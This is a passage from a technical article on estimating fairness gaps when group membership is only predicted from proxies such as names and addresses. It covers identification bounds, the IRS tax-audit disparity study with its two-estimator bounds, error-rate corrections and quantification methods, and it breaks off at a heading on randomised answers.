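With finite samples, the auditor has to estimate p(Z) and m(Z), and errors in these estimates affect the estimated ends of the set. Kallus and colleagues reduce this problem with cross-fitting. The auditor divides each dataset into several parts, fits the two prediction models on all parts but one, and applies them to the part left out, repeating this until each part has been left out once. The auditor then adds correction terms based on how far the predictions for the left-out people differ from their actual decisions and groups. In large samples, errors in the prediction models then barely affect the estimated ends, even with flexible machine learning models that need a lot of data to become accurate.

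Each estimated end is then approximately normally distributed, with a standard error the auditor can compute. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimated lower end to 1.96 standard errors above the estimated upper end, and in large samples it covers the whole identification set at least 95% of the time. As the samples grow, the interval shrinks towards that set rather than towards a single point, as an ordinary confidence interval would. The method works only if most people's proxy values are away from the points where the formulas switch expressions, such as where p(Z) equals m(Z).

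The bounds hold however the decision depends on group, but only if the probabilities are right for the audited population. If the proxy model gave probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 in the two neighbourhoods instead of 0.7 and 0.3, the auditor would compute a set from 36 to 56 points and conclude that the gap is at least 36, when the true gap is 10. An overconfident proxy model is especially dangerous because it makes the set narrower as well as wrong.

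### Mortgage applications

Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They kept white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. A random 0.1% of the records, 14,903 applications, stood in for the lender's file, and the full set stood in for the census. The proxies were the applicant's county, income, or both.

When each racial group was compared with the other two combined, the identification set was wide and contained the true gap for every choice of proxies. The confidence intervals were only slightly wider than the sets, and none ruled out a gap of zero. Nearly all of the uncertainty therefore came from not observing race and decision together, so a larger sample would have reduced it very little.

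None of the proxies predicted approval well. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county hardly narrowed the set. But a large county usually contains many people of every group, so these results don't show how wide the set would be with surnames and census tracts. The bounds contained the true gap, but this is a weak test. The researchers estimated both the racial shares and the approval rates from the full set of records, and bounds computed from accurate inputs must contain the true gap.

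With three groups, bounding each pair's gap separately leaves out some information, because an approval that goes to a Black applicant cannot also go to an Asian one. So the researchers also computed which combinations of the white–Black and white–Asian gaps are possible. These combinations form a region in a plane. The researchers traced its boundary by finding the farthest possible combination in each of many directions. They found each point by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. They proved that the estimated regions approach the true ones as the samples grow, but did not provide confidence intervals for them.

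### Assuming smoothness

An auditor may be willing to assume that people with similar proxy values are similar in other ways. If Black applicants make up 8% of approved applicants with incomes of $50,000, they probably make up about 8% of those with incomes of $51,000. Kallus and colleagues express this as a limit on how fast the share can change:

|P(A = u | Y = y, Z = z) − P(A = u | Y = y, Z = z′)| ≤ d(z, z′),

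where d is a measure of the distance between two proxy values, scaled by the auditor. A smaller d means a stronger assumption. The limit rules out some ways of filling in the free cells, because the cells for one income now constrain those for the next.

The two datasets cannot show that the smoothness assumption is true, but they can refute an extreme version of it if no way of filling in the cells satisfies it. In the mortgage study, the researchers applied the assumption to income and used the smallest scale, and so the strongest version, that the data did not refute. The set of possible gaps shrank enough to show that white applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same. The size of that gap and the direction of the gap between white and Asian applicants remained unclear. A milder version of the assumption would have left a wider set.

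Choosing the smallest scale that fits the data is risky, as the two-neighbourhood example shows. The share belonging to group a differs between the neighbourhoods by 45 points among both approved and refused applicants. An auditor who assumes that neither difference exceeds 50 points gets a range of possible gaps from about 1 to 94 points, which contains the true gap of 10 and excludes zero. But the data also permit the assumption that both differences are zero, which leaves 87 points as the only possible gap. Assuming no difference is implausible for two such different neighbourhoods and more plausible for neighbouring incomes. Even so, the auditor needs a reason to choose a particular scale beyond its consistency with the data.

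### Warfarin doses

The bounds can be informative when the proxies are strong. The right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, varies greatly from patient to patient. Kallus and colleagues used records of 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients whose doctors had found the right dose by adjusting it over several weeks. They built an algorithm that predicted each patient's dose from the other data and recommended a high dose if the prediction exceeded 35 milligrams a week.

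This study measured the difference between groups in the true positive rate, not demographic parity. The true positive rate is the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the algorithm recommended one. The bounds follow from the same inequalities, but the cells involve the dose a patient needed as well as the one recommended. The doses came from a random half of the records, and race came from the other half. The proxies were variants of two genes, the patient's current medications, or both.

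With the genetic proxies, every value in the set for Asian patients compared with the others was below zero, so the algorithm missed a larger share of the Asian patients who needed a high dose than of the other patients who did. For Black and white patients, neither type of proxy alone showed the direction of the difference. Using both narrowed the sets considerably and showed, at the 95% confidence level, that the algorithm served Black patients better than the other two groups combined.

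In the pairwise comparisons, the genetic proxies showed that white patients fared better than Asian patients, and adding medications showed that the difference was large. The direction of the difference between white and Black patients remained unclear throughout. This is compatible with the result for Black patients against everyone else, because "everyone else" includes Asian patients, for whom the algorithm did worst.

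The two genes are unusually good proxies because they are related to race and also help determine the right dose. The algorithm also used them, so they partly predict its recommendations. Auditors of lenders have no comparable proxies, because census tables leave out most of the financial facts behind a loan decision.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Bounds computed from surnames and small areas can still be too wide to be useful. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, applied such bounds to models that predicted who would vote in the 2016 election in six southern US states. They had 150,000 voters per state and computed race probabilities from names and census block groups, which are smaller than tracts. The bounds on the gap between Black and non-Black voters always contained the true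 gap, but they consistently spanned −50 to +50 points. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that such bounds have "limited utility even for directional estimates". Their own bounds were 3.8 times narrower on average, but the auditor must also know the true race of some of the voters to compute them.

Kallus and colleagues anticipated the complaint about wide sets, replying that the width reflects real ambiguity and that a wide set is "an important warning about drawing any conclusions from highly flawed data". Any method that gives a narrower answer from the same two datasets must make an additional assumption. The paper also notes that if a wide set lies entirely on one side of zero, there must be a gap, whatever the relation between race and the decision. The width also helps an auditor decide whether to pay for better proxy data.

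This reply answers the charge that the bounds are uninformative, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether to investigate a lender whose gap could be anywhere from −14 to +94 points. The lender might point out that this range includes zero and present that as evidence of equal treatment, although the range also includes 94. The regulator also can't tell whether this lender's gap is larger than that of a lender whose range is −12 to +92 points. To go further, the regulator needs either data that record race and decisions together or an assumption about the lender. If the regulator makes an assumption, the bounds are still useful because they show how much of the conclusion depends on it.

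The middle of the set can be far from the true gap, and an average over the set depends on how much weight each possible distribution gets. Giving equal weight to every possible value of the free cells produces an estimate of 40 points for all four lenders in the two neighbourhoods, although the lenders' true gaps are 10, 40, 36 and 100 points. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) similarly averages the fairness measure over the joint distributions that fit the separate datasets. In its simulations, the average came close to the true value and the bounds always contained it, but the simulations covered only three variables and one fairness measure.

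## Bounds from two estimators: the study of US tax audits

Bounds that assume nothing about the lender are often too wide to act on, and estimators that give a single figure rely on assumptions that most lenders probably violate. An auditor may not know how badly a lender violates an assumption but may have good reason to think it does so in a particular direction. That can be enough to produce two estimates, one above the true gap and one below it. Researchers from several universities, the US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this approach to measure how much more often the IRS audits Black taxpayers than others.

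### The linear estimator

One of the two estimates is the weighted gap. The other is the linear estimator, the slope from regressing the decision on the predicted probability of belonging to group a. The regression fits a straight line to approval rates plotted against that probability. The line's height at a probability of 1 is the estimated approval rate for group a, and its height at 0 is the estimated rate for group b. The slope is the difference between the two heights.

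The slope equals the true gap, apart from chance, if the probabilities are calibrated and the decision depends on the proxies only through true group, which is non-differential error again. Among people whose probability is p, a share p belong to a and get loans at the rate μ(a), and the rest belong to b and get loans at the rate μ(b). Their combined approval rate is

p × μ(a) + (1 − p) × μ(b) = μ(b) + δ × p,

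which is a straight line with slope δ. Weak proxies make the slope harder to estimate precisely, but they don't bias it.

The lender who looks only at group approves 70% of applicants in the high-income neighbourhood, where p is 0.7, and 30% in the low-income one, where p is 0.3. The slope is 40/0.4 = 100 points, which is the true gap. For the lender who looks only at income, the slope is 100/0.4 = 250 points, which is impossible. This happens because the estimate extends the line well beyond the two neighbourhoods, to probabilities of 0 and 1, where it gives approval rates below 0% and above 100%.

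Baines and Courchane in effect used the linear estimator when they regressed mortgage interest rates on BISG probabilities. This estimator overstates the Black–white difference, as it did in their study, if Black borrowers with a higher predicted probability of being Black pay higher rates than other Black borrowers.

### Two covariances

In the tax study, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, derive the bias of both estimators. (The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025.) Let G equal 1 for members of a and 0 for members of b. With calibrated probabilities and a large sample,

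weighted gap = δ − E[Cov(Y, G | p)] / Var(G),

linear gap = δ + E[Cov(Y, p | G)] / Var(p).

The first covariance is positive if members of a get loans more often than members of b with the same predicted probability of being in a. The second is positive if, within each group, people with a higher predicted probability get loans more often.

The formula for the weighted gap is a more practical form of the earlier one, which required comparing people with the same surname and address. Few people share both. An auditor who knows some people's true group can instead sort those people into bands of similar probability and compare the groups within each band. If the probabilities are calibrated, both versions give the same average covariance.

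Variances are positive, and the two covariances enter the formulas with opposite signs, so the true gap lies between the weighted and linear gaps if the covariances are both positive or both negative. The weighted gap is the lower limit when they are positive and the upper limit when they are negative.

The lender who favours a among neighbours approves 80% of a and 60% of b in the high-income neighbourhood, and 40% and 20% in the low-income one. The first covariance is positive, and the weighted gap is 19.2 points, 16.8 too low, as before. Within each group, approval is 40 points higher in the high-income neighbourhood, where the probability is 0.4 higher, so the second covariance is 0.21 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0336. Dividing by Var(p) = 0.04 gives 84 points. The linear gap is therefore 36 + 84 = 120 points, and the true gap of 36 points lies between the two estimates.

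For the lender who favours b among neighbours, the first covariance is negative because b does better in each neighbourhood. The second is still positive because both groups do better in the high-income neighbourhood. Both estimates are therefore too high.

| Lender | True gap | Weighted gap | Linear gap | First covariance | Second covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours b among neighbours | 10 | 18.4 | 115 | Negative | Positive |
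| Looks only at income | 40 | 40 | 250 | Zero | Positive |
| Favours a among neighbours | 36 | 19.2 | 120 | Positive | Positive |
| Looks only at group | 100 | 16 | 100 | Positive | Zero |

The estimates for the two lenders who favour one group among neighbours are almost the same, but they enclose the true gap for only one of them. The auditor cannot tell which from the estimates alone. To find the signs of the covariances, the auditor needs knowledge of the lender or data on people whose group is known.

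The true gap can also be larger than both estimates. Suppose a lender of subsidised loans approves 80% of group a and 10% of group b in the high-income neighbourhood, and 90% of group a and 20% of group b in the low-income one. The true gap is 66 points, the weighted gap is 7.2 and the linear gap is 45.

In every row of the table, the weighted gap is 16% of the linear gap. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the ratio of the two is always Var(p)/Var(G). Weighting also multiplies the true gap by this ratio when errors are non-differential. The ratio ranges from 0 for useless proxies to 1 for perfect ones, so better proxies bring the two bounds closer together.

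The two estimates therefore also always have the same sign, and the range between them never includes zero. This is not strong evidence that a gap exists, because the assumption that both covariances are positive already rules out a negative gap. The data are used to estimate the size of the gap, and a negative slope would refute the assumption.

An upper limit of 120 points is useless by itself, but the auditor can combine it with the assumption-free range of −12 to 92 points to get a range of 19.2 to 92. Elzayn and colleagues did this for the tax data with a linear program that found the largest and smallest gaps consistent with both the data and the assumed signs. Its limits were almost identical to those from the two estimators.

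### 148 million tax returns

According to Stanford HAI, the university's artificial intelligence institute, the study became possible after a presidential order required federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with Stanford researchers on anonymised data from about 148 million tax returns for 2014. The IRS had audited about 780,000 of these returns, or 0.53%.

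The researchers used BIFSG to predict the race of the main filer on each return from first name, surname and location. They matched each address to a census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 people. They had all three proxies for 73% of returns and used whichever were available for the rest. The average predicted probability of being Black was 12.2%, the same as the Black share of the US population.

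In this study, Y = 1 means that the IRS audited the return, and p is the probability that the taxpayer is Black. An audit is unfavourable, so a positive gap now means that Black taxpayers fare worse.

The weighted estimator gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimator gave 1.71% and 0.36%, a gap of 1.34 points. If both covariances are positive, each group's true audit rate and the true gap lie between the two estimates. In that case, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The assumption-free bounds could not show even which group the IRS audited more often.

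The limits are closer together than in the two-neighbourhood example because names and block groups predict race much better than knowing which of two neighbourhoods someone lives in. The weighted gap is about 60% of the linear gap, compared with 16% in that example.

### Why both covariances should be positive

Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect positive signs before they tested them. Many audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers and pays out the difference if the credit exceeds the tax they owe. Claimants can receive more by claiming a child, but the child must live with them for over half the year and be related to them in a specified way. Unmarried claimants may be more likely to fail to meet these rules, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. Names and addresses only partly capture this difference in marriage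 rates, so Black taxpayers probably face more audits than others with the same predicted probability of being Black.

The second covariance compares taxpayers of the same race. Some research finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and the IRS audits poorer taxpayers more often over part of the income range. Among Black taxpayers, those with a higher predicted probability of being Black would then be audited more often.

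To test the signs, the researchers needed people whose race they knew. They matched tax records by name and address to voter files from North Carolina, where most voters have reported their race. This produced about 2.5 million matches, covering 47% of the state's taxpayers, and the tests used 1.6 million of them. Treasury staff did the matching separately from the main analysis and excluded all information about voting and party.

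The first covariance was 29 standard errors above zero and the second about 14, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Both were also clearly positive among EITC claimants alone. Among other taxpayers, the first was clearly positive but the second was indistinguishable from zero. For them, the weighted gap of 0.10 points is therefore a well-supported lower limit, but the linear gap of 0.18 may not be an upper limit. The true gap among non-claimants in the North Carolina sample was 0.20.

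### Can North Carolina stand for the country?

The matched taxpayers differ from the national population of taxpayers in other ways besides where they live. They had registered to vote, and their names and addresses agreed closely enough in both files to be linked, which probably excludes many people who had moved. Elzayn and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the national population on predicted race, type of return, gender, dependents, joint filing and whether the IRS had audited the return. Both covariances remained clearly positive.

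The weights cannot correct for differences that tax records don't capture. But the method takes only the signs from North Carolina, and the national returns supply the size of the estimates. This requires much weaker assumptions about the sample than using its gap as an estimate for the country. Reweighting raised the true gap in the matched sample from 0.84 points to 1.28 but did not change the signs, so an estimate taken directly from North Carolina would have depended heavily on the weights.

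The researchers repeated the test with voter files from Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, South Carolina and Tennessee and found similar results. These files dated from 2023, nine years after the tax year, and matched only 23% to 39% of taxpayers. All seven states are in the South, so the signs could still differ elsewhere. Elzayn and colleagues cite a working paper by Derby, Dowd and Mortenson that independently found the gap in audit rates in a national but unusual group, residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments.

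Both formulas also assume that the predicted probabilities are calibrated, but in North Carolina they were too spread out. A regression of true race on predicted probability had a slope of 0.83, so a 10-point difference in predicted probability corresponded to a difference of only about 8 points in the actual Black share.

Such overconfidence makes the range too narrow. If the proxy model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, then for the lender who favours a among neighbours, the weighted gap rises from 19.2 points to 28.8 and the linear gap falls from 120 to 80. The range still contains that lender's true gap of 36. But for the lender who looks only at group, the linear gap falls from the correct 100 points to 67, so the range no longer contains the true gap.

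Elzayn and colleagues corrected the probabilities by replacing each one with its fitted value from the regression of true race on predicted probability. For the linear estimator, this is the same as dividing the estimate by the slope, which gives 1.34/0.83, or about 1.62 points. The weighted estimate fell to 0.77 points. In the North Carolina sample, the formulas imply recalibrated estimates of about 0.5 and 1.1 points, on either side of the true gap of 0.8.

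The researchers also changed the proxies. The gaps in the table are in percentage points and cover all taxpayers, whether or not they claimed the EITC.

| Version of the analysis | Weighted gap | Linear gap |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Only taxpayers with all three proxies | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Address alone | 0.70 | 1.74 |
| Income and marital status added, 1% sample | 1.02 | 1.55 |
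| Recalibrated to North Carolina | 0.77 | 1.62 |
| Recalibrated to the reweighted sample | 0.74 | 1.54 |

The version that uses only addresses avoids BIFSG's independence assumption, but its range is wider, as expected with weaker proxies. Sampling error in the proxy model also matters more than one might expect given the huge number of returns. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the weighted gap was 0.81 to 0.82 points, but the dual-bootstrap interval was 0.73 to 0.91. For the linear gap, the dual-bootstrap interval was 1.17 to 1.46.

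The headline figure of 4.7 times therefore makes the upper limit look more certain than it is. Recalibration, which corrects a known fault, raises the upper limit by 15% to 21%. The lower limit changes less, and even its smallest value in the table, 0.70 points, exceeds the overall audit rate of 0.53%.

Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025), in *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, tested BIFSG by linking tax data to records of race. They found that it assigns people who are not white too high a probability of being white, and that it understates differences in the EITC between white and other taxpayers. They studied the EITC rather than audits, but the first formula predicts such an understatement when taxpayers with similar names and addresses still differ in outcome by race.

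### Where the gap comes from

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than others, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. But these two differences explain only part of the audit gap. Among claimants alone, the gap was between 1.95 and 2.89 points, larger than in the whole population. In Elzayn and colleagues' preferred breakdown, unequal audit rates among claimants account for 70% to 73% of the overall gap. This share ranges from 32% to 83% in other reasonable breakdowns, which count the effect of unequal claim rates differently.

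The IRS does not know taxpayers' race, and software chooses most of the EITC returns it audits. The researchers therefore looked for the cause in what the software is designed to find. They used nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had selected at random for thorough audits between 2010 and 2014, so the results show what taxpayers in general got wrong. They simulated different rules for choosing which of the EITC returns in this sample to audit, keeping the overall audit rate the same. The rates below are weighted estimates.

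| Rule for choosing EITC returns | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underreported tax, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |

A rule that targets the most underreported tax mainly finds people who hide business income, and the EITC claimants who underreport the most are disproportionately not Black. Selecting for overclaimed credits instead mainly finds people who claim children they are not entitled to claim, an error more common among Black claimants. Government documents describe the main IRS programme for auditing EITC claims as aimed at overclaimed credits, and simulating that rule produced audit rates close to the actual ones.

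The model's errors probably add to the gap, since the rule based on predicted overclaims produced a larger gap than the one based on actual overclaims. One possible reason is that the birth records the IRS uses to check family relationships lack the father's identity for 54% of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% of those on other claimants' returns. This makes it harder to confirm that a Black father is entitled to claim his child.

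The simulated rates are less certain than the main result because the North Carolina tests established the signs only for the audits the IRS carried out, and the signs may differ under another rule. The researchers report that the linear estimator leads to similar conclusions, but its estimate is always a positive multiple of the weighted estimate, so it could not have reversed the direction of any gap.

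Selecting returns for audit by predicted underreporting instead of predicted overclaims would also raise the yearly cost from $13 million to $134 million and the underreporting detected from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion. The average audit of an EITC return costs the IRS about $23, or $370 if the return reports substantial business income.

### What the IRS did

In a May 2023 letter, Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, gave the Senate the agency's initial findings and wrote that it needed more time to understand the causes. By September, the IRS (2023) had told the Senate Finance Committee that internal work with the Treasury had validated the study's general findings, and that the number of EITC audits was a major cause of the gap.

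In the September letter, the IRS announced that it would substantially reduce audits by mail focused on the EITC and certain other credits in fiscal year 2024. It had also changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, which its tests suggested would make audits more productive and reduce the disparity. It was testing two other ways to select EITC returns and promised to publish the results. Werfel said in spring 2024 that the agency had acted to "dramatically reduce" the number of these audits and had changed how it selected them, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*.

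If the IRS halved the audit rates of both Black and other claimants, the gap in percentage points would also halve, but the IRS would still audit Black claimants about three to four times as often as other claimants. To reduce that ratio, the IRS would have to change how it selects claimants for audit.

### Tests on voters

The tax study could check its bounds against a known gap only in the matched samples. The voter study by Elzayn and colleagues, which shares several authors with the tax study, tested the same method on predictions of who would vote, using data in which the researchers knew everyone's race. They also extended the theorem to measures such as the true positive rate. For that measure, the auditor applies both estimators only to people who actually voted, and the conditions on signs and calibration must hold among those people.

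In each of the six southern states, the researchers used the true race of only 1,500 of the 150,000 voters to check the signs of the covariances, then computed both estimates for all 150,000. In every state and for all three fairness measures, the range contained the true gap once they allowed for sampling error. It was up to 5.5 times narrower than the assumption-free range and almost always showed the direction of the gap.

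The comparison is somewhat uneven because the assumption-free bounds don't use the 1,500 voters whose race is known. An auditor could use those voters to estimate the gap directly. If a quarter of them were Black, a 95% confidence interval for the demographic parity gap would be at most about 12 points wide. The assumption-free bounds were about 100 points wide, and narrowing them by the average factor of 3.8 would leave them about 26 points wide. The small sample alone would probably have been more informative about this gap than the bounds it helped to justify.

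The bounds are more useful when the people whose race is known do not represent the population. In the tax study, these people were voters in North Carolina. Their data could provide evidence about the signs, even though it could not be used to estimate the size of the national gap reliably.

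## Correcting with known error rates or a labelled subsample

Elzayn and colleagues knew the race of 1,500 voters, but used this labelled subsample only to check two signs. An auditor can also use such a subsample to estimate how often the proxy model is wrong, and then correct the measured gap with those error rates instead of bounding it.

### Dividing by the shrinkage factor

If errors are non-differential, wrong labels multiply the true gap by a known factor, 1 minus the two shares of wrong labels. Dividing the measured gap by this factor recovers the true gap. In the example with 1,000 applicants and a proxy model that is right for 93.5% of them, the factor is 1 − 0.36 − 0.023, or about 0.62. Dividing the measured gap of 11.1 points by it gives the true gap of 18 points.

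The division magnifies chance errors too. With 1,000 applicants, the measured gap has a standard error of about 4.8 points. The corrected gap's standard error is 1.6 times as large, at 7.7 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 33 points. With a factor of 0.2, the standard error would grow fivefold, and the auditor would need 25 times as many applicants to bring it back down. The correction doesn't strengthen the evidence that a gap exists, because the estimate and its standard error grow in the same proportion.

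The factor also depends on the mix of groups. If the auditor took the factor from a population where a and b were the same size, it would be 0.77, and the corrected gap would be only 14.5 points. The rates at which the model mislabels members of each true group, here 20% of b and 5% of a, carry over more easily from one population to another. The auditor can also use them to calculate the mix. If 12.5% of applicants have the label b, the share who belong to b is (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 10%.

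The correction fails badly when errors depend on the decision. In the two-neighbourhood example, 30% of each label is wrong, so the factor is 0.4 and the measured gap of 46 points becomes 115, although the true gap is 10. An auditor can at least see that a gap above 100 points is impossible, but the correction can also produce wrong figures that look plausible. In the North Carolina insurance audit, mixing alone would have shrunk the true Black–white difference of $2.66 to $1.71. Scaling up the measured $3.42 in the same proportion gives $5.32, twice the true difference.

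### Separate error rates for approved and refused applicants

The way around this is to measure the errors separately for each decision. The lender who favours b among neighbours approves 100 applicants and refuses 100, and an auditor who labels people by neighbourhood gets these counts:

| | From a, labelled a | From a, labelled b | From b, labelled a | From b, labelled b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
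| Approved | 49 | 6 | 24 | 21 |
| Refused | 21 | 24 | 6 | 49 |

Let t be the share of group a that the proxy model labels a, and f the share of group b that it labels a. Among approved applicants, t is 49/55 = 0.89 and f is 24/45 = 0.53. Among refused applicants, t is 21/45 = 0.47 and f is 6/55 = 0.11. Both rates are higher among approved applicants because most of them, in both groups, live in the high-income neighbourhood, where the model labels everyone a.

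If a share s of the approved applicants belongs to a, the share labelled a is t × s + f × (1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = (share labelled a − f) / (t − f).

For approved applicants, this is (0.73 − 0.533)/(0.891 − 0.533) = 0.55, and for refused applicants it is (0.27 − 0.109)/(0.467 − 0.109) = 0.45. So 55 of a's 100 applicants and 45 of b's 100 got loans, a gap of exactly 10 points. If the auditor used the overall rates of 0.7 and 0.3 in both calculations, they would conclude that 107.5 of the 100 approved applicants belong to a, and would again get a gap of 115 points.

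Zhu and colleagues give this correction in a form that works for any number of groups. For a decision y, let h be the list of the true groups' rates of receiving y, and h̃ the same list for the predicted groups. Let D and D̃ be diagonal matrices holding the true and predicted groups' shares of the population. Let T be the matrix whose entry in row u and column v is the probability that someone from group u who received y has the label v. Then

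h = (Tᵀ D)⁻¹ D̃ h̃.

The equation sets equal two counts of the people who have both decision y and a given label. D̃h̃ is the count by label, and TᵀDh is the count by true group, redistributed among the labels. The errors can depend on the decision, because T can differ between approvals and refusals.

*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler version in which one matrix of known error probabilities applies to everyone. The method is for training fair classifiers, but it first estimates each group's rate by correcting the numerator and denominator separately. The paper also derives a measure of how noisy the matrix is, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the inverse of its transpose. This measure is 1 for perfect labels, 2.5 if 30% of each group gets the wrong label, and 5 if 40% does. The paper suggests estimating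 the matrix from a small sample whose true groups are known. For the lender above, however, using one matrix for everyone would still give 115 points.

Decision-specific rates are harder to obtain because the auditor needs people whose group, label and decision are all known, and these people should come from the lender under audit. A lender's policy determines which members of a group get approved, and so affects how often the proxy model mislabels approved members. If the auditor used rates measured at the lender who favours group a among neighbours, the estimated gap for this lender would be 28 points, even though both lenders serve the same 200 applicants and the auditor uses the same proxy model for both.

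### Error rates from three proxy models

Zhu and colleagues show that an auditor can sometimes find the error rates without knowing anyone's true group, by comparing the labels from three proxy models. Suppose that the three models have the same error rates and that their errors are independent among people of the same true group. With two groups, the three unknowns among approved applicants are then a's share, t and f.

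The share of people one model labels a gives one equation, the share two models both label a gives a second, and the share all three label a gives a third. If half of the approved applicants belong to a and each model is right for 80% of each group, these shares are 50%, 34% and 26%. Solving the equations recovers the group's 50% share and the models' 80% accuracy. There is also a mirror-image solution in which every model is right only 20% of the time, which the auditor rules out by assuming that the models do better than chance. Repeating the calculation for refused applicants gives the other set of rates.

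The crucial assumption is that the models make their mistakes independently. If the three models were copies of one another, all three shares would be 50%, and the only solution would be that the models never make a mistake. The auditor would then leave the measured gap uncorrected. Models that share only some of their mistakes also appear more accurate than they are. Three models that predict race from names will tend to share mistakes, since they can all misclassify a Black applicant whose surname is common among white people.

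Zhu and colleagues recommend using models trained on different data sources, and suggest statistical tests on the predictions as a rough check for independence. These tests are hard to interpret because any models that predict the same attribute reasonably well will agree more often than chance. To check whether they also do so within each true group, the auditor would need to know people's true groups.

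The method was tested on the seven COMPAS models whose gaps were off by 41% to 51% when measured with labels from three name-based classifiers. Weighting by the predicted probabilities increased the error to between 58% and 67%. Correcting with separate matrices for each decision reduced the error to between 15% and 45%, though for two of the seven models this was slightly worse than no correction. Using a single matrix for everyone did better, with errors of 11% to 31%.

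Surprisingly, the version with the stronger assumption performed better. Zhu and colleagues explain that the requirements on the proxy models may fail within the smaller groups of people who received the same prediction. Estimating a single matrix uses more data, so the estimates vary less, which can outweigh the bias from ignoring the decision.

Their other test used CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, to measure the gap between men and women in how often a model predicted a smile. The researchers used one real proxy model, added random errors to its predictions, and simulated the other two proxy models. The table gives the error as a percentage of the true gap.

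| Accuracy of the proxy model | No correction | One matrix | Separate matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 7 | 21 | 5 |
| 76% | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| 65% | 51 | 19 | 10 |
| 58% | 78 | 9 | 20 |

Correcting with the separate matrices always improved on the uncorrected gap, and with the worst labels it removed about three-quarters of the error in the gap. But the researchers designed the label errors to meet the independence requirement, so the test only confirms that the method works when its assumption holds. COMPAS is closer to what an auditor would face.

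### Estimating group shares instead of labels

The corrections so far use the labels only to estimate each group's share of approved applicants and of refused applicants. Machine learning researchers call this task quantification and have developed several methods for it. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) applies them to the demographic parity gap. The auditor runs the lender's model on a labelled set of people, then trains one quantifier on those it approves and another on those it refuses. The estimated shares, together with the overall approval rate, give the gap by Bayes' rule.

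The thresholded estimator counts labels, and the weighted estimator adds up probabilities. The formula (share labelled a − f)/(t − f) is called adjusted count, and a variant uses probabilities instead of labels. Another method, SLD, corrects the probabilities. It starts with the group's share in the labelled set and takes the average probability among the audited people as the new share. It then rescales everyone's probability to fit the new share, takes the average again, and repeats this until the share stops changing. For example, if a group makes up 50% of the labelled set but turns out to be 20% of the audited people, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

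These methods are designed for use when the mix of groups differs between the labelled and audited people but members of each group otherwise look the same. Fabris and colleagues simulated such differences by resampling three datasets. In Adult, from a 1994 US survey, and CreditCard, from a Taiwanese bank, the groups were men and women. In COMPAS, they were Black and white defendants. The table gives the average error in the gap, in percentage points. In the last column, the auditor assumes that the group shares among approved and refused people match those in the labelled set.

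| Data | Group mix | Thresholded | Weighted | Adjusted count | SLD | Labelled shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Different | 38.2 | 29.9 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 39.7 |
| COMPAS | Different | 54.1 | 33.7 | 49.5 | 16.9 | 34.9 |
| CreditCard | Different | 34.5 | 32.5 | 34.1 | 19.0 | 33.4 |
| Adult | Same | 12.0 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS | Same | 35.3 | 3.0 | 38.1 | 13.5 | 2.9 |
| CreditCard | Same | 17.7 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

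Where the mix differed, SLD was the best method on all three datasets, though an average error of 17 or 19 points is still too large for most audits. The differences were extreme. In one set of trials, the share of men among the people refused ranged from none to all, so the true gap on Adult ranged from −70 to 90 points, compared with about 30 in the labelled set. A lender's applicants would rarely differ that much from the labelled people, but they could differ in ways the simulation left out, such as members of b having different surnames.

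Where the mix was the same, prediction added almost nothing, because an estimate from the labelled people alone was as good as any method's. Adjusted count did very badly on the two harder datasets, where the predictors barely separated the groups. This meant t and f were close together, so small errors in estimating them became large errors in the gap. With about 1,000 labelled people, some of its estimates on Adult were −100 or 100 points, the most extreme values possible.

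The weighted estimator did well here partly because the attribute predictors used every feature the audited model used, so the model's decisions are independent of the protected attribute given the proxies. An auditor with only names and addresses would probably have errors larger than 1 to 3 points.

Fabris and colleagues also tried training a single quantifier on everyone. SLD and the probability version of adjusted count became much less accurate, and their corrected estimates of the shares could be worse than those from counting labels. Using a single quantifier this way is the same mistake as using overall error rates for the lender who favours b.

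### Randomised answers

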